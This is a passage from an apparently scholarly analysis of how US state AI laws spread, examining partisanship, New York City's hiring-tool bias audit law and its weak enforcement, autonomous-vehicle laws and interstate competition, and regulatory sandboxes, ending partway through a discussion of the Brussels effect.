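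Scholars have described the party result in opposite ways. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi said unified Democratic states had "a proclivity" to adopt AI policy. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, cite the same study for the view that unified party government does not appear to explain adoption.

Both readings are possible because 27 laws are too few to tell which is right. The model has about 15 explanatory variables. Even with only one, a yes-or-no variable such as unified Democratic control, and adoptions split fairly evenly between the two groups of states, the standard error would be about 0.4 by a rough calculation. If the true effect were 0.64, the size of DellaVigna and Kim's party coefficient for the 2010s, a study this small would miss it at the usual 5 percent level about two times in three. The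 lack of a significant neighbour effect is equally weak evidence that neighbours do not matter.

The inflation result is even less reliable. Parinandi and colleagues used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, and the data cover only about six years. Anything else that distinguished the high-inflation years would look like an effect of inflation.

The model also treats all AI laws as the same policy. Utah's Senate Bill 96 of 2020, which set up a partnership between universities and companies, counts as an adoption just as a limit on hiring software would. A state that created a study commission after its neighbour restricted insurers would therefore seem to follow its neighbour. DellaVigna and Kim avoided this problem by tracking one policy at a time, which is hard for AI because most rules have only a few adopters.

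The border variable can also miss borrowing between distant states. Maryland's hiring law took its definitions from a bill in Washington State, on the opposite coast. Parinandi said in the interview that states were not yet passing copycat laws, but that the null result did not rule out diffusion. The Maryland case supports the second remark better than the first.

Parinandi and colleagues had more data on individual legislators, with over 1,700 votes on 32 roll calls. They separated bills that protect consumers from the rest, which mostly promote economic development. Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes on consumer protection bills (84 percent versus 99.8 percent). The parties did not differ consistently on the other bills. Most Republicans voted yes even on consumer protection bills, but bills that reach a final vote usually pass, so the roll calls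 leave out the bills that met the most resistance.

Votes on AI also became more partisan over the period. At first the two parties differed less on AI than on the average bill, but by the last year they differed more.

### More bills, and different leaders

The data in that study stop in August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Legislatures then took up many more AI bills. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 from 2019 to 2024, of which 142, or about 16 percent, passed. That is close to the 15 percent in Parinandi and colleagues' smaller set.

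*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 bills introduced up to October 2025. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions associated with an outcome rather than estimating the average effect of each condition. Two combinations were associated with many bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, and high income with a Democratic governor. A Republican-leaning electorate alone was associated with few bills, as was an older population combined with either low income or a Republican governor.

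Researchers concluded that some states lack the capacity to legislate on AI and others lack the appetite. Appetite seems to matter more for bills that protect individuals. Only Democratic-leaning states with both high incomes and high poverty, such as California and New York, introduced many such bills.

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, found that high-income states with Democratic-leaning electorates were among the places where AI bills tended not to pass. They speculate that technology companies there persuade legislators to slow bills down. Richer and better-educated states also had higher failure rates. The states that introduce the most AI bills are therefore not necessarily the ones that pass laws for others to copy. DellaVigna and Kim similarly found that, across all policies, larger and richer states were no more likely to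 be the first to adopt a law, and that the only reliable demographic predictor was the share of people living in cities.

Pass rates differ by subject roughly as Rogers's scheme would predict. Legislatures passed 44 of the 114 bills on "responsible governance" (38.6 percent). These bills mostly build institutions and oversee government's own operations, so they are compatible with what legislatures already do, and few private firms have a reason to fight them. Transparency bills, which include rules on deepfakes and chatbots, had a pass rate of 15.5 percent, and bills protecting individuals passed least often.

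These rates will change, because about 80 percent of the transparency bills were still pending. Employment may be an exception to the pattern. Denford and colleagues reported that it was the only subject in their earlier count where a significant percentage of bills had become law.

The studies' explanations are also less well supported than their percentages. The study of passage used six conditions, which would produce 64 combinations even if each were a simple yes or no. With 50 states, at least 14 combinations have no example, and some of the others have only one.

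### How AI became a party issue

Jacobson and colleagues studied when legislators begin to treat an AI bill as a party matter. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. Of these, 65 percent thought it better to regulate AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about the form of regulation, with 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans choosing formal government rules.

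Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so percentages for that group have a margin of error of around 15 points. The gap over formal rules is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the survey could easily have missed a moderate gap on whether to regulate now.

Jacobson and colleagues then studied the hearings and votes behind laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identified four things that can set off a party split: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who testifies, and which existing policy field the bill falls into.

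A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that courts use to score defendants' risk when deciding on release before trial. Its supporters first wanted to require proof that the software was free of racial bias. Opponents denied that such bias existed or said that the existing bail system was worse. The Republican sponsor dropped the bias requirement but kept a rule letting the public inspect the software, even where companies claimed trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The American Bail Coalition, whose members insure bail bonds and stood to lose business to the software, had helped draft it.

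The closest comparison comes from Illinois, where the type of policy changed but the state and the field stayed the same. The 2019 law on video interviews required notice and consent, and a Republican representative supported it, arguing that it only made employers inform applicants. A 2021 bill required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. It had no enforcement provisions, yet a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. The comparison is imperfect because the debate had also moved from privacy to racial bias, and votes on AI bills were growing more partisan everywhere.

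In 2021, Colorado's bill on insurers' use of data passed on a party-line vote, with ten insurance associations on one side and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups on the other. But a year later, some Republicans voted for limits on face recognition in schools and policing. Six academics testified for those limits, and the police were divided.

Jacobson and colleagues studied four of the five regulatory laws enacted in 2019–2022. They acknowledge that they could not observe bills killed by a party split. This matters most where one party cannot pass a bill alone, because only bipartisan bills become law there, and a study of enacted laws will make AI look less divisive than it is. The four cases can show that an outcome is possible, such as a Republican legislature voting unanimously to regulate AI when an established industry wants it to, but not how often it happens.

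In all the roll calls, bill counts and case studies, party matters most when a rule restricts private firms to protect people from unfair treatment, and much less when a bill promotes investment or organises the government's own work. For hiring, this suggests that notice rules can spread to states run by either party, while audit and reporting duties will spread mainly among Democratic states. DellaVigna and Kim's study of older policies is still the better source for the size of the party effect, because none of the AI studies covers enough enacted laws to measure it.

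## Learning: what other legislatures took from New York City's hiring audit law

Bias audit laws are the best test so far of whether legislatures learn from one another's AI rules. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers and state auditors have since examined the results, which were poor. Legislatures that learned from those results should either not have copied the law or have fixed the parts that failed.

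### Which tools Local Law 144 covers

Laurie Cumbo sponsored the first version of the bill in early 2020. The city enacted it in late 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains what it covers in a set of answers titled *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). To be covered, a tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI; help the employer make employment decisions; and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

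Most disputes turn on the third condition. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer meets it in any of three ways:

- by relying solely on the tool's output, such as a score, tag or ranking
- by giving that output more weight than any other criterion
- by using it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way, including by a person

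If an employer gives a résumé-scoring tool 40 percent of the weight, an interview 35 percent and a skills test 25 percent, the law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to 33, 34 and 33 percent, the law no longer covers the tool, although applicants face the same software. Nobody outside the company can see the weights, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the employer's judgement about whether the law applies.

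The law covers only jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or remote jobs attached to one. It applies to screening at any stage, so an employer is still covered if a manager makes the final choice but the employer used software to decide which candidates reached that manager. The law does not apply when a company uses AI to search a bank of résumés or to invite people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position.

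### The audit, the summary and the notice

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor must not have worked on the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve or license auditors. A vendor can arrange an audit for its customers, but the employer remains responsible for making sure it is done.

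Auditors normally use records of how the tool treated real applicants, and they may pool records from several employers, even for different kinds of jobs. If there are too few records, they may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. They may not guess an applicant's race or sex from other information.

The employer must then post a summary on the employment section of its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days before using such a tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, if there is one, but the employer need not offer one.

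Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. A single violation fined at the top rate every day for a year would cost $547,500.

The law does not require an employer to act on a bad audit result. The department tells employers to consult other discrimination laws, and refers applicants who complain of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

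### The impact ratio and the four-fifths benchmark

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 of the men and 51 of the women. The rates are 40 percent and 34 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

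Employers usually compare the ratio with 0.8. This "four-fifths rule" comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a group whatever the employer intended. The women in the example are above the benchmark at 0.85. If the tool had advanced only 45 of them, their ratio would have been 0.75. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

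Local Law 144 uses the calculation but not the benchmark. The department's rule gives an example of a valid audit in which an invented tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and white applicants have a ratio of 0.58. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, though it might be sued under other laws.

A ratio above 0.8 can also be misleading. When a tool scores applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If two groups of 100 people each have 50 above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them come from the first group, the actual selection rates are 16 percent and 4 percent, a ratio of 0.25. Pooling results across jobs can also hide a disparity, because a tool that favours men for engineering jobs and women for clerical jobs can appear unbiased when an auditor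 combines the two.

A further problem is that the audit's ratios exclude applicants who do not state their race or sex. In the example with 51 successful women, suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 51 / 200, or 25.5 percent, and their ratio 0.64. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.26. Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published audits that gave the number of such applicants and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 percent.

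On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines behind the benchmark rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still be liable under Title VII for practices with a discriminatory effect.

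The city's calculation does not depend on the guidelines, but the department defines race and sex groups by reference to another federal requirement, the workforce report that large employers file with the EEOC each year. According to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026), the Trump administration wants to abolish that report. New York could easily write its own list of categories, but a legislature that copied the city's text would also be relying on the federal report.

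### What employers published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 audit reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

These figures do not measure compliance, because an employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University students, and the student investigators did not submit applications,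 so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Even so, 5 percent is far below the 64 percent of companies that said in a 2022 trade survey that they used AI or other automation to screen résumés, as reported in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those audits were below 0.8. That could mean the tools are fair, but there is reason to think that employers with bad results did not publish them. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have little reason to publish a low ratio, because the law sets no minimum and publishing one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

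Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because it is a share of audits, while Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios. If an audit contains 20 ratios and each has a 2.3 percent chance of being low, more than a third of audits will have at least one low ratio.

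Some of the audits provided no useful evidence about the tool. About 16 percent of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The law requires an audit every year, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, described a Stanford study showing that tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

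The law may have changed what some employers do in ways the audits don't show. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Dropping the tools counts as a success only if the human screeners who replaced them were less biased, and nobody has measured that. Wright and colleagues concluded that it is impossible to know whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

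### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the 311 hotline about AI hiring tools never reached it.

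The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the 17 involved requirements such as the auditor's independence and the quality of the data, and that nobody has confirmed they were breaches. It also reports that all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled by Cornell and the ACLU. The comparison therefore shows how poorly the city checked companies that had tried to comply, but it doesn't cover the much larger number that had published nothing.

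Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected, so their firm benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. But their account of the city's response is specific. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller found.

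Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more to enforce the law. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no proactive investigatory powers, while the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. A legislature copying the law would need to add investigatory powers if Wright and colleagues are right, or to have a willing and better-funded agency enforce it if the Comptroller is right.

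The city's agency has become more energetic under Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and became commissioner in early 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has also enlarged the department's budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. The study does not cover private employers, where most of the uncertainty lies.

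### The bills that followed

Legislators in at least six other jurisdictions proposed audits or similar checks on hiring tools at about the same time as New York City or soon afterwards, though not all of them were copying its law.

| Jurisdiction | Bill | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Washington DC | Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act, 2021 and again in 2023 | Yearly audits of algorithms used in hiring, housing, education and lending |
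| New Jersey | A4909, 2022, and later bills | A bias audit in the past year before anyone could sell a hiring tool |
| Vermont | H.114, 2023 | Limits on monitoring workers and on automated decisions about them |
| Massachusetts | H.1873, 2023 | Notice of monitoring, and impact assessments of workplace algorithms |
| Pennsylvania | HB 1729, 2023 | Bias audits of hiring tools and notice to applicants |
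| New York State | Several bills from 2023 on | The city's audit with a wider scope, and a right for applicants to sue |

None of these bills passed before its legislative session ended. No report has emerged of a later version becoming law by December 2026, but this is weaker evidence than a legislature's own records. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, describes three New Jersey bills (S3263, S4279 and A3854) as still pending in 2026.

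New Jersey's first bill is the closest to a copy of New York City's. It regulated the sale of tools, as the earliest draft of the city's bill had done before the city moved the duty to employers. The Washington DC bill is the weakest example of learning from the city, because it covered many fields and its sponsors introduced it only a month after the New York City Council voted. The Vermont and Massachusetts bills belong to a broader effort to limit electronic surveillance at work. Only the New Jersey, New York State and Pennsylvania bills clearly use the same policy instrument as the city's law.

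### The designs that became law

Illinois and California also regulated AI in hiring, but neither required employers to commission an audit. Illinois's HB 3773, signed in August 2024, amends the state's Human Rights Act. It requires notice, bars the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, and makes employers liable for using AI that has the effect of discriminating against those groups. Liability covers hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, regardless of how much weight the employer gave the software.

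California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's rules on employment discrimination, took a similar approach in regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025. The regulations apply existing discrimination law to any automated system that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Employers don't have to test for bias, but if a rejected applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested the tool, how good the testing was and what the employer did about the results. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (July 2026) described increasingly complex obligations for employers that screen candidates with AI.

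These designs avoid the main weaknesses of the city's law. An employer cannot escape the rules by giving a tool's score less weight, because they also cover software that merely assists a decision. A discriminatory effect is itself a violation, and civil rights agencies and courts that already hear discrimination claims enforce the rules. However, the public learns nothing about a tool until someone sues, and applicants rejected by software may never suspect they have a reason to. A state could combine the two approaches by requiring published audits and making employers liable for discriminatory effects.

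Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* reports that many other states have been amending their laws to allow claims based on discriminatory effect, while federal agencies retreat from such claims. These amendments also regulate hiring software, whether or not legislators had AI in mind.

### Did legislators learn from the results?

The dates greatly weaken the case that other legislatures learned from New York City's hiring audit law. The outcomes do fit that explanation, since the law performed badly, no other jurisdiction is known to have enacted a copy, and two large states adopted designs without its main faults.

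The first systematic evidence about New York City's law became public in January 2024. Bills in Washington DC, New Jersey, Vermont, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania already existed by then, so their sponsors had copied, or arrived at independently, an untested idea. California's council published its first draft in March 2022, more than a year before New York City began enforcement, and an Illinois legislator introduced HB 3773 in February 2023. Neither state can have chosen its basic approach because of the New York evidence, though either could have used it when revising its text, and Illinois passed its bill four months after the first study appeared. Illinois also had its own experience with its 2019 video interview law.

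New York State's bills are better evidence of learning, because their sponsors said they wanted to close the loophole for tools that do not play the predominant role in a hiring decision. Even so, the sponsors probably learned from the text, since anyone who read the city's final rule in April 2023 could see that an employer might escape it by giving the tool less weight. Fixing a flaw in the text is a sensible way to improve a law, but it differs from waiting to see whether audits reduce discrimination. Legislators could learn from the city how hard the law is to enforce, but not whether it reduced discrimination, because there are no figures on discrimination before and after the law.

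The failed bills also don't show that legislators rejected the audit, because most AI bills fail. If one bill in each of the six jurisdictions had a 15 percent chance of passing, roughly the average for state AI bills up to 2024, all six would fail 38 percent of the time (0.85⁶ = 0.377). Bills that protect individuals pass less often than average, so six failures would be even more likely. The bills would probably have failed even if no legislator had heard of Wright and colleagues' study.

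Party control explains where the bills appeared better than it explains what passed. Democrats controlled the whole government in California, Illinois, New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts when these proposals were before them. California and Illinois acted, while the other three did not pass their audit bills. Divided government is a plausible obstacle in Pennsylvania, where Republicans held the Senate, and in Vermont, which had a Republican governor. Party control cannot explain the choice between an audit and a liability rule, because Democratic governments faced both options.

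Lobbying is a stronger rival explanation, partly because it affected the New York law before anyone else could learn from it. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on the public comments showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool and the decision to leave out traits such as age and disability. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by NYSSCPA, an accountants' society, the original rule would have required most employers using these tools to audit them, but the final version was narrower. But the city kept "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" in the definition, although one commenter in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) asked it to delete them.

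This makes New York's results hard for other legislatures to interpret. A weak result could mean that bias audits do not work, or that they do not work when employers decide whether to have one. The evidence supports the second explanation much better, because so few employers published an audit that audits have barely been tested. Gerchick and colleagues therefore recommend improving the system by having employers submit audits to a central public repository, keep old ones available, use a standard format and cover more protected groups. Business lobbyists can use the same facts to argue that audits do not work, and they had alternatives to offer, including a template bill that the software company Workday promoted in several states.

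Older evidence on smoking laws helps in judging whether New York City's law pushed New York State to act. In *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), Shipan and Volden asked whether city smoking restrictions made a state law more or less likely between 1975 and 2000. They considered two opposite effects. In a "snowball effect", city laws show state legislators that a policy is popular and workable, and businesses in those cities ask for the same rule everywhere. In a "pressure valve effect", the people who most wanted the rule already have it, so they stop pressing the state. The two effects can cancel out, which would make city laws appear to have no influence.

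They found that city laws led to state laws where health advocates were strong and the legislature was more professional, with better-paid members, larger staffs and longer sessions. Where those conditions were missing, the laws were more likely to spread no further than the city.

New York has one of the most professional legislatures in the country and well-organised civil rights groups, so, based on the smoking evidence, the city's law should have made a state law more likely, a snowball effect. Bills have been introduced in Albany, but none has become law. One difference is that a smoking ban was a visible success that a state could extend, whereas the audit law gave its advocates little to show. Shipan and Volden expected successful local policies to snowball more than failing ones, though they did not test this. The city's law may also have acted as a pressure valve, reducing demand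 for a state law, since more than two-fifths of the state's people live in the city. Neither effect can explain New Jersey, because New York City's law relieves no pressure on legislators in another state.

New York State was willing to regulate AI in this period, and enacted the RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models. In its testimony on a package of new city AI bills, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked the City Council to consider whether the bills are necessary now that the state has acted. This reverses the pressure valve argument by using a state law as a reason for the city not to act.

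## Competition: lighter rules to attract firms, and one product for every market

A government may respond to another's rule because the rule affects where firms do business, whether or not it worked. This competition can make AI rules looser or stricter, depending on what brings a firm under them. If a rule applies where a company builds or tests its product, the company can move, so a government that wants its business has a reason to be lenient. If a rule covers everyone who sells to customers in a place, a company can escape it only by giving up those customers. A government with a large market can therefore be strict, and some companies will find it cheapest to sell a version that meets its rule everywhere. Other governments can then adopt the same rule at little cost to the firms already following it.

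### Driverless cars

Nevada, the first state to authorise driverless cars, passed a second law in 2017 that let fully driverless cars onto its roads. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017), a brief for the state's legislature, gave the law's two aims as safety and attracting the industry. The law required firms to report certain crashes and barred local governments from taxing the cars or adding their own requirements.

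Arizona competed with neighbouring California by having fewer rules. In December 2016 California ordered Uber to stop testing self-driving cars in San Francisco until it had the proper permits. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the company and said that California "puts the brakes on innovation", according to WGBH's *Arizona Governor Helped Make State Wild West for Driverless Cars* (2018). The Arizona Department of Transportation advertised in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that the state required no special permits or licences. The next year California passed three bills that removed some restrictions on testing. This sequence is consistent with competition between the two states, though Stinnesbeck does not link the bills to Uber's departure.

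In March 2018 Ducey went further and allowed cars with nobody at the wheel. Arizona's lenient rules had attracted Uber's testing, and on 18 March one of the company's test cars, with a human operator aboard, killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Ducey called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to meet his expectations on safety, Fortune (2018) reported, and suspended the company's tests.

The laws spread over more than a decade. By March 2014 only California, Florida and Michigan had joined Nevada, along with the District of Columbia. By November 2017, 21 states had passed laws. *AV Compliance Is Still a State by State Slog for Now*, a late 2024 survey by the law firm FBT Gibbons, counted 35 and found that no state had banned the cars. Both totals include laws that only set up a study or task force. Alabama, Kentucky and South Dakota authorised driverless operation in 2024, according to Route Fifty's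 *Self-driving cars aren’t here yet, but states are getting the rules ready* (2024). In 2025 legislators in 25 states introduced 67 bills, but only four states and the District of Columbia enacted any, according to Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules in place* (2025).

*Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a state-by-state table from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, shows what the laws permitted by July 2026. Twenty-eight states allowed some deployment, meaning use beyond testing, although Louisiana, Michigan and Virginia limited it to certain vehicles or services. Eight states and the District of Columbia allowed only testing, and 14 states had no specific rule. At least 13 of the 28 required no more insurance than for an ordinary car, while California, Nevada and New Mexico required at least $5 million. Six of the eight testing-only states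 also required at least $5 million.

The absence of a specific rule is hard to interpret. Arizona attracted Uber's self-driving car tests partly because nothing in its law stopped them, so a state with no statute may be the most lenient competitor. A researcher who counted only statutes would record Arizona in 2016 as a state that had not yet acted.

### Did the states compete, or learn, or follow their party?

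Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, sorted the laws passed up to 2023 by subject. Eighteen states had authorised testing on public roads, but only five had addressed the privacy of data the cars collect. The researchers found that north-eastern states were more cautious and southern states such as Texas and Florida more permissive. They also wrote that states compete for firms, and that firms can use this to extract favourable terms. But their study is descriptive, and they left what drove adoption to later research.

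A year later, *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy in the American States* (2024) used interviews and data on pairs of states to examine that question, considering both learning and competition. It reported "substantial evidence" that states learned from one another, with help from intergovernmental organisations and private companies.

Most of the early state laws on driverless cars came before there was much to learn from. In November 2017, when 21 states had laws, no company was running a driverless taxi service for the public, so legislators can't have been copying laws that had proved safe. They could have learned how to write a workable statute or which terms companies would accept, and both count as learning under Maggetti and Gilardi's broad definition. But when legislators learn from a company which terms it will accept, that is hard to tell apart from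 competing to attract it.

The wording of the laws fits this reading. By FBT Gibbons' count, 22 states that let the cars operate require them to be capable of obeying traffic law. Twenty require that a car be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if its system fails. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a report for the District of Columbia's transport department, traces much of the shared vocabulary to an engineering society's levels of automation and to a uniform act that a national body of law commissioners drafted in 2019. States may have competed over whether to allow the cars while borrowing the conditions for allowing them.

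Partisanship is the other rival explanation, and it fits the current map closely. Of the 24 states that voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and allow at least testing of driverless cars, all but Ohio allow deployment. Of the 12 states that voted for Kamala Harris and allow at least testing, five allow deployment. These figures don't show why each state acted when it did, and the 2024 vote is a poor guide to Nevada's politics in 2011. Still, a finding that Republican states followed one another on driverless cars would not by itself show that they were competing for companies.

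Legislators seem to believe that they are competing for companies. The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2021) gives this as a reason why their laws tend to accommodate developers. The belief matters even if it is wrong, because a state may loosen its rules to attract a company that would have come anyway.

### Why leniency has limits

California has kept its robotaxi industry despite its stricter rules, which suggests that competition between states does not always lead to lighter ones. Robotaxis now carry passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles, as well as in Phoenix, Austin, Las Vegas and Atlanta. A company can test wherever the rules are lightest, but it must follow California's rules to sell rides in San Francisco. As companies move from testing to selling rides, large states have less reason to fear that strict rules will drive them out.

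Buckley and colleagues describe Texas's approach as fairly hands-off, but in 2025 the legislature tightened the rules by requiring commercial operators to obtain state authorisation. Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement and a process for public complaints.

Opposition has also grown now that jobs are at stake. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reported that bills to broaden use of the cars had stalled in at least eight states that year, including New York and Maryland, after campaigns by labour groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO. Almost nobody stood to lose from a permissive law in 2011, so the early spread of these laws is a poor guide to how fast a permissive rule will spread once the technology is replacing workers.

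### Sandboxes and the Council's model act

A state can also offer leniency one company at a time through a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes particular rules for a company's trial within set limits. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organisation that writes template bills for state legislators, completed a Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2024. According to the libertarian Cato Institute, the act would let companies apply for "regulatory mitigation agreements" that reduce the state's rules for a fixed period, purpose and number of users.

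The Cato Institute believes that the model act has influenced several states. Utah's original law cannot be an example, because its sandbox took effect in May 2024, three months before the Council finished its text. If either borrowed from the other, the Council borrowed from Utah. Texas created its sandbox in 2025, after the model act existed, but its programme differs significantly in structure from Utah's, so it is unlikely that the two states simply copied a single template.

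Utah has gone furthest in medicine, where states decide who may prescribe. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that an AI system from Nolla Health could begin issuing new acne prescriptions in October without a doctor's visit. It may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

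Arizona asked Uber for nothing special in return for its offer, while Utah's pilot has doctors checking the results. If Utah publishes how often the doctors disagreed with the software, other states will have a kind of evidence that New York City's hiring law never gave them. A sandbox set up to attract companies can therefore also give states useful evidence. It can equally end up as advertising, because the companies that apply are probably those most confident of doing well, and a trial of 500 closely supervised patients may reveal little about a rare harm.

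A state also needs burdensome rules before it can benefit from waiving them. Medical licensing laws contain many, but most states have few AI rules for general business software, so a legislature that copied the Council's act might find that no company had much reason to apply. A state can waive only its own law, not the federal rules on medical devices.

### When firms carry a strict rule abroad

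FBT Gibbons points out that no state's driverless car rules are strict enough that meeting them guarantees compliance everywhere else. Permits, insurance policies and notices to cities are also not built into the car. For these reasons, California's rules do little to change how a company operates in Texas.

The European Union's rules often do reach beyond its borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, and its de facto form occurs when companies follow an EU rule in countries that do not require it. Bradford sets five conditions for this. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, kept the list but widened most of the items:

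| Condition | Bradford's idea | What Siegmann and Anderljung add |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | The EU market is too large for firms to abandon | The EU's share of world sales, and whether a few multinationals dominate the industry |
| Regulatory capacity | The EU can write and enforce demanding rules | Expertise, consistency among member states, power to punish, and acting first |
| Stringency | The EU's rule is stricter than other countries' rules | It need only be stricter on some points |
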